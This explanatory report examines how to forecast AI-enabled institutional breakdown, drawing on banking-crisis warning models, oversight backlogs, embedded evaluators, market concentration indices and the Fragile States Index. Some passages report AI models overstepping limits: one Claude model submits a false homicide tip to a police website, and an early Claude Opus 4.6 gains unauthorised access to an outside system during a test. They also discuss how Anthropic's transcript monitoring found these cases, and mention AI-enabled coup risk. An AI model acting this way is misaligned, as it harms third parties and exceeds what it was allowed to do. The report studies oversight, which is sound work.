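Several officials who handled the 2008 crisis thought nobody could have predicted it. Henry Paulson, then the US Treasury secretary, has said such crises are "unpredictable in terms of cause, timing, or the severity when they hit". Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, tested this view with data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They counted a banking crisis when depositors and other short-term lenders pulled their money out in a panic, or when bank shares fell by more than 30% and many banks failed. By this definition, a crisis began in 4% of country-years.

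Their warning sign is a "red zone", a period when borrowing and asset prices have both grown quickly over the previous three years. A country is in the business red zone if growth in business debt relative to GDP is in the top fifth of all cases (a rise of about nine percentage points or more) and growth in share prices is in the top third (about 30% or more after inflation). The household red zone uses household debt and house prices in the same way.

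A crisis began within three years after 45% of the country-years in the business red zone and 37% of those in the household red zone. In normal times, when neither debt nor prices had grown fast, the figure was about 7%. These are the results for the two zones, for combinations of them, and for a "yellow zone" with looser thresholds:

| Warning | Country-years with the warning | Crisis within three years (precision) | Crises with a warning (sensitivity) |
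|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 34 (45%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Household red zone | 114 | 42 (37%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| Either red zone | 170 | 61 (36%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Both red zones | 19 | 15 (79%) | 7 of 44 (16%) |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 103 (20%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |

41 of the 75 business warnings were false alarms, as were 72 of the 114 household warnings. Some of these were only early: the United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006 and its crisis began in 2007, so the warnings for 2002 and 2003 count as false.

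The business red zone's precision of 45% is far higher than the Task Force's 7% mainly because banking crises are more common. A crisis followed within three years of 12% of all country-years, which gives the red zone a lift of about 3.8, compared with 4.3 for the Task Force model in its best decade. The red zone is no better at picking out the dangerous cases, but its warnings are much easier to act on because nearly half of them come true.

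The precision figures also rest on fewer separate events than they seem to. Denmark was in the business red zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007 and had a crisis in 2008, which counts as three correct warnings. The 79% figure is based on 19 country-years in both red zones, and eight of those came from three booms, in Japan in the late 1980s and in Spain and Iceland in the mid-2000s.

Greenwood and colleagues had set the thresholds with data from the whole period, so they also tested whether the result depended on hindsight. When they used only data available at the time, being in the business red zone added 34 percentage points to the risk of a crisis instead of 38, and being in the household red zone added 24 instead of 30. The pattern also held when they ended the analysis in 2000, before the 2008 crisis. An official in 2005 could have known to look for this pattern, because Claudio Borio and Philip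 Lowe had published evidence in 2002 that fast growth in credit and asset prices predicts banking crises.

The yellow zone caught nine more crises and missed nine. Seven of the missed crises, including Japan's in 1997 and 2001, came soon after an earlier crisis, before debt and prices had time to boom again. Predicting a relapse seems to require different indicators from predicting a first crisis.

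Looking at one country at a time also misses the danger from abroad. In 2007 Germany was far from both red zones, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in each. A model that included this global measure put Germany's risk of a crisis within three years at 37%, and Germany had one in 2008. An agency that uses little AI itself could similarly be at risk if it depends on others that use a lot.

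Whether a false alarm rate of more than half is acceptable depends on what a false alarm costs. Greenwood and colleagues considered a case where early action, such as making banks hold more capital, reduces the damage from a crisis by 30% but costs 2% of a year's GDP if no crisis was coming. They assumed a crisis costs 150% of a year's GDP in total. With these numbers, the best cut-off would catch 68% of crises, and about 31% of its warnings would come true. The 30% and the 2% are illustrative, and the researchers say they lack rigorous estimates of either. They also found that growth was fairly normal after false alarms and took this as a hint that false alarms cost little, but growth after a boom that ended without a crisis doesn't measure what stopping the boom would have cost.

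### Which countries suffered most in 2008?

Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tried to explain why some countries suffered more than others. This should have been easier than forecasting a crisis, because they already knew that one had occurred and when. Their data covered 107 countries and more than sixty possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier.

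Nobody can measure the severity of a crisis directly, so they inferred it from changes in GDP, share prices, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating. Their model has two parts:

yᵢⱼ = βⱼξᵢ + νᵢⱼ

ξᵢ = γ₁xᵢ₁ + γ₂xᵢ₂ + … + ζᵢ

Here ξᵢ is the hidden severity of the crisis in country i, yᵢⱼ is one of its four visible signs, and each x is a possible cause. ν and ζ are errors, and β and γ are estimated weights. Rose and Spiegel added the causes one at a time, controlling for the country's population and income.

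The model's ranking of severity was mostly plausible, with Iceland at the top, although Japan came out as barely affected, partly because the yen rose, even though its output fell severely. The only possible cause that robustly explained the ranking was how much the stock market had grown relative to GDP between 2003 and 2006. The rule of law, control of corruption, capital rules for banks and the official powers of bank supervisors made no reliable difference. Supervisors' ability to intervene early in a troubled bank was associated with a milder crisis in one of five versions of the analysis, but with so many causes and versions, a few such results would appear by chance.

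Rose and Spiegel concluded that early warning models were unlikely to predict future crises accurately, because the models would also have to get the timing right. In a 2011 update, they tried other measures of severity and other samples of countries and still found few reliable indicators. Countries with current account surpluses, which earn more abroad than they spend there, seemed better protected. Richer countries seemed to suffer more, the reverse of what the Task Force found for civil wars and failing states.

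The negative result is weaker evidence against credit booms as a warning sign than it looks. Rose and Spiegel measured credit growth by the ratio of credit to GDP in 2006, which can be high in a country where it hasn't grown for years. They also mostly tested causes separately, whereas Greenwood and colleagues found that the risk was highest when business debt and share prices had both grown fast. A crisis followed within three years in 45% of those cases, compared with 19% when debt had grown fast but share prices had not, and 11% when share prices had grown fast but debt growth was average.

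*Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?* (Frankel and Saravelos, 2012) tested structural warnings more directly, using indicators from literature published before the 2008 financial crisis to avoid choosing them with hindsight. Of 83 earlier studies, 50 had found that a central bank's reserves of foreign currency helped to predict crises, and 48 had found the same for the real exchange rate, which measures how expensive a country's goods are compared with those of other countries. Both indicators also helped to predict how countries fared in the 2008 crisis. Countries with larger reserves in 2007 did better on several measures of severity, and those whose goods had recently become relatively more expensive were more likely to see their currencies fall.

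Frankel and Saravelos think they found more useful indicators than Rose and Spiegel did probably because of how they dated the shock. They measured it from late 2008 to early 2009, while Rose and Spiegel used figures for whole calendar years. Much of 2008 passed before the worst of the crisis, so annual figures mix the shock with the months before it. If they are right, Rose and Spiegel missed useful indicators because they used annual figures.

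### Build-ups and fixed conditions

These studies suggest a distinction, mostly missing from the instability models, between fixed conditions and build-ups. Fixed conditions are features of a country or institution that change little from year to year, such as the legal powers of its bank supervisors. Build-ups are strains that grow over a few years, such as rising debt. In finance, build-ups have generally given better warnings than fixed conditions.

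Rose and Spiegel provide the clearest comparison because they test both the level of an indicator and its change. The size of a country's stock market relative to GDP in 2006 had no detectable link with the severity of its crisis, but the growth in that ratio over the previous three years was their one robust predictor. This may be partly circular, because a fall in share prices is one of the four signs of severity, and shares that have risen a lot have further to fall. Greenwood and colleagues' main estimates also compare each country with its own average, so lasting differences between countries can't explain them.

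Build-ups can also help with timing, because they change over time within a country. There is reason to expect debt booms in particular to end badly, because lenders and borrowers assume good times will last and take on debts that make sense only if they do. An ordinary disappointment is then enough to cause trouble.

The evidence is mixed, though. Rose and Spiegel found no reliable link between the severity of the 2008 crisis and growth in house prices, the most famous build-up before it. But their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Frankel and Saravelos's best predictor, the level of reserves, measures how well prepared a country was at one point in time, not how much strain had built up.

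The reserves result makes more sense given that the two studies asked different questions. Greenwood and colleagues forecast where and roughly when a crisis would begin, while Frankel and Saravelos took a worldwide shock as given and asked which countries would be hurt. A build-up helps answer the first question, while a buffer, such as reserves or spare staff in an agency, may help answer the second. Forecasters of AI-enabled breakdown face both questions, since many institutions could encounter the same new AI system in the same month.

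For AI, a build-up might occur when a ministry hands decisions to AI faster than it trains people to check them. NIST's database of software flaws had a similar build-up when submissions outgrew the time its analysts had. But a rise in AI use alone may be a poor warning, because AI use could grow for decades without causing a breakdown if the capacity to check it grew too. Rising share prices were also a poor warning when debt had not risen with them.

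Some breakdowns may also come too fast for such a warning. On average, the business red zone first appeared 2.9 years before a crisis and the household red zone 3.7 years before, so yearly data were frequent enough. But the American democracy score fell 24% in a single year, and V-Dem didn't publish the figure until the following year.

Patterns from one group of countries may not hold in another. The business red zone worked about equally well in developed and developing countries, adding 33 and 39 percentage points to the risk of a crisis. The household red zone added 30 points in developed countries but only 2 in developing ones. Greenwood and colleagues are reluctant to conclude much from the household result for developing countries, which rests on just 106 country-years of data. Still, anyone who applied a household warning built on rich countries to poor ones might have been badly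 misled, and a model of democratic decline built mostly on poorer countries could fail in richer ones.

### What finance has that AI lacks

Greenwood and colleagues could test all this because economists had spent decades assembling the data. The data covered more than 1,200 country-years and 50 crises, and most countries have long reported debt relative to GDP in much the same way. They also had three lists of past crises. The lists differ (one includes crises in Britain in 1984 and 1995 that another leaves out), but the red zone gave broadly similar results with each, so the finding doesn't depend on one team's judgement of what counts as a crisis.

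There is no comparable list of AI-enabled breakdowns, and data on how far institutions depend on AI go back a few years at most. Suppose 42 countries began reporting such data today and breakdowns were as common as banking crises. After three years there would be 126 country-years of data and about five breakdowns. A warning sign based on three-year growth could not have appeared by then, because it needs three years of data before its first warning. Even a sign that needed no earlier data would have appeared only about eight times if it were as rare as the business red zone.

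The banking system may be the best place to start. Financial regulators have begun to monitor how much banks depend on AI, and forecasters could add those figures to a record of crises that covers most of a century.

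## How can oversight capacity and market concentration be measured?

Oversight capacity is the staff, skills, access, legal powers and speed with which a body can examine and correct those it oversees. A single figure, such as a headcount, can't capture all of this. Legal powers can mislead too. Rose and Spiegel found that the official powers of bank supervisors made no reliable difference to how badly a country suffered in 2008. Forecasters therefore need to measure separately what a body has, what it may do and what it achieves:

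| | What to count | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Staff, budget, skills | Staff may lack access or spend their time on other work |
| Powers | Rights to get information, inspect, publish and penalise | The body may never use them |
| Performance | Time to detect a problem, backlog, share of errors corrected | Nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed |

Public bodies that examine advanced AI have very different powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its general-purpose models and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation work mainly through agreements with developers and can't fine anyone. A body without such powers can still find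 problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

Headcounts are harder to compare. In 2025 the Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that included people working on research, innovation and AI adoption. A forecaster would want to know how many staff examine models, and how many of those could find a flaw the developer had missed.

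### How a backlog grows

Suppose a complaints body can close 110 cases a month and receives 100. Then AI makes complaints easy to write, and 200 arrive each month. The backlog B at the end of month t is

B(t) = max(0, B(t − 1) + arrivals − capacity)

so it grows by 200 − 110 = 90 cases a month. After a year it stands at 1,080, and a new complaint waits nearly ten months for its turn. If complaints then fell back to 100 a month, the body could clear only ten old cases a month and would need nine years to catch up.

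Output figures would hide the problem, because the number of cases closed each month would rise from 100 to 110 when the surge began, which looks like a 10% improvement. The backlog and the age of the oldest open case would reveal it. Before the surge, the best warning would have been the body's low spare capacity.

Spare capacity matters even without a surge, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model with random arrivals and handling times, the average number of open cases is

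arrivals ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

An agency that can handle 110 cases a month has 10 open cases when 100 arrive each month, 21 when 105 arrive and 109 when 109 arrive. An agency whose staff are always busy is the easiest to overwhelm, though it may look efficient.

The body could also avoid a backlog by doing less work on each case. To close 200 cases in the time it once had for 110, its staff would have to spend 45% less time on each. The backlog would stay at zero, but more mistakes would get through, so forecasters also need to measure quality.

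### When the deadline can't move

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, can't let a backlog build up. Authors had to submit papers for the 2027 conference by 2 November 2026, and STOC promised decisions by 1 February. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and thought there might be many more without new rules. They introduced the rules, but STOC's public list still reached 1,665.

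STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the problem to AI tools, which make it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee has 99 members, so each member would have about 17 papers to read even if each paper had only one reader. Each author may now submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Reviewers may use AI if the authors consent.

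The videos could save a lot of time because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper solely for a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits. This makes sense for a conference that wants speakers who can answer questions, but an important result could be rejected because its author explained it badly. Checking only whether STOC met its deadline would not reveal that the standard had changed. The videos may also reduce the workload because STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its video doesn't arrive on time.

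Other organisations have limited what they accept. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. SocArXiv, an online archive of social science papers, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that this was partly to ease the pressure on its moderators.

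Each of these announcements has a date and a stated reason, as does NIST's decision to stop analysing every software flaw. None came from a regulator, and a cap on submissions isn't a breakdown, but forecasters could collect such announcements from courts, regulators and licensing offices long before any of those institutions stopped working.

### When one body passes its backlog to another

Software security has several queues, one after another. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its leading models to find flaws in software. Many of the flaws are in open-source programs, where a few maintainers, often volunteers, have to check each report and write the fix. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives these figures for 2 November, based on an analysis by Patrick Garrity of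 the security company VulnCheck:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by AI | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The fixes amount to 4% of the 5,276 distinct flaws in the ledger, but only 0.6% of everything the AI found. Both figures are correct, so critics and defenders can each quote the one that supports their case.

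The backlog of unfixed findings was also growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the September ledger had 26,153 findings and 202 fixes, and that two months later there were nearly 12,000 more findings but only 15 more fixes.

Part of the delay was at Anthropic. In October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had checked about 6,000 by hand. It said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It then introduced a tool that lets maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once.

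This shortens Anthropic's queue partly by adding to the maintainers' queues. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and six were confirmed but minor. A forecaster who tracked only Anthropic's backlog would have seen the change as progress.

The count of fixes understates how much maintainers and companies have repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the figures didn't support part of the criticism. The dashboard covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Some open-source fixes are also hard to see because not every patch comes with a public notice, as eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K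 Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* notes. Maintainers were still under strain, and some had already asked Anthropic to slow down when it had disclosed only 530 serious flaws.

By the end of November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and 629 were confirmed as patched, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The number of confirmed patches had almost tripled in four weeks. Maintainers may have caught up on some repairs, or Anthropic may have got better at recording fixes they had already made. Forecasters can't use the increase as evidence of faster repair until they know that both figures count the same thing.

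### How long until anyone notices?

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model submitted the tip.

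The delay did little harm in this case. The website's records showed the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police. The filter worked even though neither the police nor Anthropic responded quickly. If a more convincing tip had got through, detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone told them where it came from.

The 81 days also combine the time Anthropic took to discover the tip with the time it then took to tell the police. A forecaster should record the two separately if possible, because better monitoring would shorten only the first and a reporting deadline only the second. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases on federal, state and local government websites, and states that the company notified every agency involved.

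Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told that the test was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and found three others, but missed this one. It found the incident in August, while staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

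Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

That result is reassuring but weaker than it looks. A search that could detect only half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. A better test would be to hide some new, realistic incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

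### Errors that nobody finds

The share of errors that a body corrects is harder to measure than its backlog, because nobody knows how many errors there were. One solution is to plant some, as in the hidden-incident test. Another is to have two people check the same files separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's errors, so a reasonable guess is that they caught half of all the errors, which makes the total

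20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Between them they found 25, so about five are still in the files.

This works only if the reviewers make independent mistakes. If both use the same AI model, they will probably overlook some of the same errors. If they agree on 14 errors instead of 10, the estimated total drops to about 21, which is the number they have found between them, so no undetected errors appear to remain. An agency that bought the same AI model for all its reviewers could therefore see its estimated error rate fall while it became worse at catching errors.

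Šucha (2026), in *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, shares Hartzog and Silbey's worry about a slower loss of skill and points out that output measures won't reveal it, because AI keeps output up. Šucha proposes regularly testing what staff can do without AI and tracking the gap between their performance with and without it.

The gap between staff scores with and without AI is hard to interpret without the scores themselves. Suppose staff score 60 without AI and 80 with it. The gap widens from 20 to 35 points if their unaided score falls to 45, but also if a better model raises their aided score to 95. Only the drop to 45 means that staff have lost skill. A forecaster would also want to know how often the AI is unavailable and, since most staff will be working with it, how often they spot its mistakes.

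### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026, the leading AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR was getting employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

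In its first assessment under close access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

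METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how the publication limits work in practice. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

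METR has shown that it will disagree with a company whose work it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days later. Models improve so quickly that an assessment published after nearly four months has little value to a forecaster as a warning.

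Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, though a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave.

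The staffing problem may be temporary, since METR reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But more money won't give it a legal right to stay. Its disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence, although both agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. A finding that would delay an important release would be a harder test of that independence.

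OpenAI announced a similar programme in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreed a scope of work with each of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Forecasters could compare such programmes by what material evaluators requested but didn't get, which findings relied on redacted evidence, and how many days passed between a finding and its publication. METR now has staff at both companies, so any blind spot in its methods could affect oversight of both.

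### Counting suppliers

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with five suppliers at 20% each scores 5 × 20² = 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it, so a score of 2,000 corresponds to five. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

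Those five may depend on fewer companies than it seems. Suppose five vendors sell AI software to a country's ministries in equal amounts. Four of them build their products on developer A's model, and the fifth uses developer B's. Among model developers, A then has 80% and B has 20%, and the score is

80² + 20² = 6,800

The ministries have five vendors but the equivalent of about one and a half model developers. If A and B both rent their computers from the same cloud company, the score at that layer is 10,000. A forecaster should therefore calculate a score for each layer and ask the vendors which developers and cloud companies they rely on, because the ministries' purchase records may not list them.

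A lower HHI doesn't always mean less risk. Suppose the four vendors that use A move half their work to B. A's share falls to 40%, B's rises to 60%, and the HHI drops from 6,800 to 5,200. If the vendors can switch quickly when a model fails, they are now safer. If they can't, a failure of B, which used to stop one vendor completely, now disrupts all five. The HHI is the same in both cases, so forecasters also need to know how long a switch takes, preferably measured during an actual switch.

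A country's score can also differ greatly from that of a single institution. If five ministries each buy all their AI from a different vendor, the country scores 2,000 but each ministry scores 10,000. The national score helps to show how many ministries could fail together, while a ministry's score helps to show how badly one vendor's failure would hurt it.

Published market shares are often incomplete, but they can still put limits on a score. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025, Amazon had 29% of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Those three shares contribute 1,410 points. The other 38% belonged to companies no larger than Google, which could add at most 482. The score was therefore between 1,410 and 1,892, so the market could have been on either side of the 1,800 line. Nvidia had more than half of the market for AI chips at the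 end of 2025, which puts that market's score above 2,500.

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index between 2,770 and 2,914. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral source. The ranking also depends on measuring company spending, since a count of individual users would probably have put OpenAI first. Menlo's figure for OpenAI had been 50% two years earlier, so even a good measure of model shares needs frequent updates.

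None of these figures shows how much a particular court or ministry depends on a supplier. Banks come closest to having such data. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the largest economies, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. Its indicators for outside AI suppliers cover how critical a service is to the banks that use it, how concentrated the suppliers are and how easily a bank could replace one. The FSB found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked data and common definitions.

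These indicators fill some of the gaps in the HHI. A bank might lose very little if its only supplier of an AI tool for summarising meetings failed, but be in serious trouble if either of its two fraud-detection suppliers did. EU rules already require banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers, including the important subcontractors behind them. That register provides the information needed to find hidden dependence on a single model developer. A government could ask its ministries to keep a similar one.

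### Are fewer developers safer?

A market with few developers is easier to oversee. With thirty skilled evaluators, an oversight body could assign ten to each of three companies, but only one to each of thirty. Fewer developers can also reach agreements more easily. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. If so, each extra competitor probably makes it harder to slow down. People who worry most about a dangerous model that nobody has examined may therefore prefer a concentrated market.

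Institutions that depend on the same developer can fail together. Suppose five ministries each use a different developer, and each developer has an independent 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that at least four ministries fail in the same year is about 1 in 33,000. If four of them share a developer, it is 1 in 20. The average number of ministries that fail each year is 0.25 in both cases, but sharing a developer makes it much more likely that nearly all of them fail at once, when at most one is left to help.

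This argument assumes that large developers are no more reliable than small ones and that developers fail independently. But a large developer may be more reliable, in which case concentration would reduce the average number of failures. And developers that train on similar data or use the same software may share flaws, in which case five of them are not independent. An HHI can't be used to check either assumption, but a record of past outages and flaws could be, if it showed which developers they affected.

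Concentration can also give a developer political power. A government that can't replace its supplier has less freedom to regulate it, as Australia found when Google threatened to withdraw its search service. It may also struggle to punish the supplier for shutting out evaluators. In the extreme case, exclusive control of the strongest models could help a small group carry out an AI-enabled coup. Public oversight could limit this power, but only if the overseers can work without the developer's help. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR disclosed this small dependence, but an agency that couldn't inspect a developer without that developer's AI would be in a much weaker position.

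A rising HHI is therefore a warning sign for both simultaneous failure and a seizure of power, provided that customers can't easily switch providers. But it may also mean that a dangerous model is less likely to escape scrutiny, at least while evaluators have secure access to the few companies that remain.

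## What goes wrong when vulnerabilities are added into one index?

A forecaster who measures oversight bodies and AI markets in detail has dozens of figures for each country. A composite index turns them into one score by scaling, weighting and adding them. Inspectors, legal powers and backlogs have no common unit, so whoever builds the index has to decide how many inspectors should count as much as the power to impose a fine. The HHI avoids this problem because it combines only market shares, which are all percentages of the same market.

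### Building an index

The standard guide to building a composite index is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its first step is to set out a theory of what the index should measure, which then guides the choice of indicators. A builder who skips this step will probably use whatever data others have already collected.

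Some countries won't have figures for every indicator. Index builders can fill a gap with the average of the other countries, or estimate the missing figure from other information about that country. If governments that publish nothing about their regulators tend to have the weakest ones, using the average would usually make their countries look less vulnerable than they are.

The next step is to put the indicators on a common scale. A popular method, min-max scaling, gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

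Scaled score = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose three countries' regulators have 10, 20 and 50 AI inspectors. If the index sets the lowest count to 0 and the highest to 100, they score 0, 25 and 100. If a fourth country with 210 inspectors joins, the first three score 0, 5 and 20, so the regulator with 50 inspectors drops from 100 to 20 without losing any of them. Measuring each country against a fixed target would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the target.

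Builders can set the weights by asking experts to divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, by asking the public, or by calculating them from how the indicators vary together. None of these methods uses data on whether breakdowns followed. The Political Instability Task Force could estimate its weights from past onsets of instability, but without a list of AI-enabled breakdowns, the builder of an AI index has to rely on judgement. Equal weights are a defensible choice, since weights estimated from a handful of cases would be mostly noise.

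After combining the indicators, builders run sensitivity tests, repeating the calculation with other reasonable choices to see how much the ranking depends on their decisions. These tests can't show that a highly ranked country is safer, because an index of political vulnerability built from irrelevant data, such as twelve measures of rainfall, might pass them easily.

### The Fragile States Index before the Arab uprisings

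The Fund for Peace, an American nonprofit, has ranked countries by their fragility since 2005. Its ranking was the Failed States Index until 2014, when it became the Fragile States Index. Each country gets a score on twelve indicators, with 10 the worst, as Inter Press Service (2010) explained, and the twelve scores add up to a total out of 120. The indicators are:

- demographic pressures
- refugees and displaced people
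- grievances between groups
- emigration of skilled people
- uneven development
- economic decline
- loss of state legitimacy
- public services
- human rights
- the security forces
- divided elites
- foreign intervention

The Fund for Peace produces the scores by combining three sources: a software search of 45 to 50 million English-language articles and reports a year, official statistics, and researchers' separate assessments of each country. A panel then reviews the final scores to check that they are in proportion across countries. The panel can catch absurd results, but it may also move the surprising scores, which forecasters most need to see, closer to what people already expect.

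These are the ranks and scores of four countries around the time of the 2011 uprisings, from the tables in Earth Policy Institute's *World on the Edge* (2011), The Fund for Peace's *The Failed States Index 2011* (2011) and a third report, by Haken, Messner and colleagues (2012), in *Failed States Index 2012*. Rank 1 is the most fragile of 177 countries:

| Country | 2010 index (2009 data) | 2011 index (2010 data) | 2012 index (2011 data) |
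|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 48th (87.9) | 48th (85.9) | 23rd (94.5) |
| Egypt | 49th (87.6) | 45th (86.8) | 31st (90.4) |
| Libya | 111th (69.1) | 111th (68.7) | 50th (84.9) |
| Tunisia | 118th (67.5) | 108th (70.1) | 94th (74.2) |

When Tunisia's uprising began in December 2010, officials had only the 2010 index, because the 2011 edition came out the following June, after the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt had fallen. The 2010 index placed Libya and Tunisia among the more stable two fifths of countries. *Egypt ranks 49 on failed states index* (Ibrahim, 2010) reported that Egypt had just improved from 43rd to 49th. Bhutan, which had no uprising, ranked next, 0.3 points behind Egypt. All four countries in the table were in the index's "warning" zone, but the zone held 92 countries, more than half of those ranked. The index did better with Yemen, which ranked 15th and also had an uprising.

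Ranks can also hide the direction of change. Egypt's score improved slightly between the 2010 and 2011 editions, but the country moved four places closer to the top of the fragility table because some other countries improved more.

Foreign Policy, the magazine that published the index, reported that Libya, Syria and Egypt moved the most in the 2012 edition. All three had already had uprisings by then.

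In a 2016 interview with the Fund for Peace's executive director, J. J. Messner, The Cipher Brief explained that the Fund's index measures current stresses and doesn't try to predict events, unlike the Task Force's model. By that standard, Libya's rank wasn't a failed forecast. But the Fund also advertises the index as making "early warning of conflict accessible to policy-makers". Even a loose warning is a prediction, so anyone who uses the index for early warning should test how well it predicts. Good Authority's *Is ranking failed or fragile states a futile business?* (2014) lists poor prediction of crises and unclear metrics among the standard complaints.

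Even a perfect measure of pressure would leave out a country's ability to cope with it. In the 2012 report, the Fund's Krista Hendry called capacities "the missing piece" and introduced a first attempt to measure them.

### What a total hides

In the 2010 index, Libya scored 69.1 and Botswana 68.6. The totals are nearly the same, but the countries had very different problems:

| Indicator (10 is worst) | Libya | Botswana |
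|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Divided elites | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| State legitimacy | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Demographic pressures | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Refugees and displaced people | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Public services | 4.2 | 6.4 |

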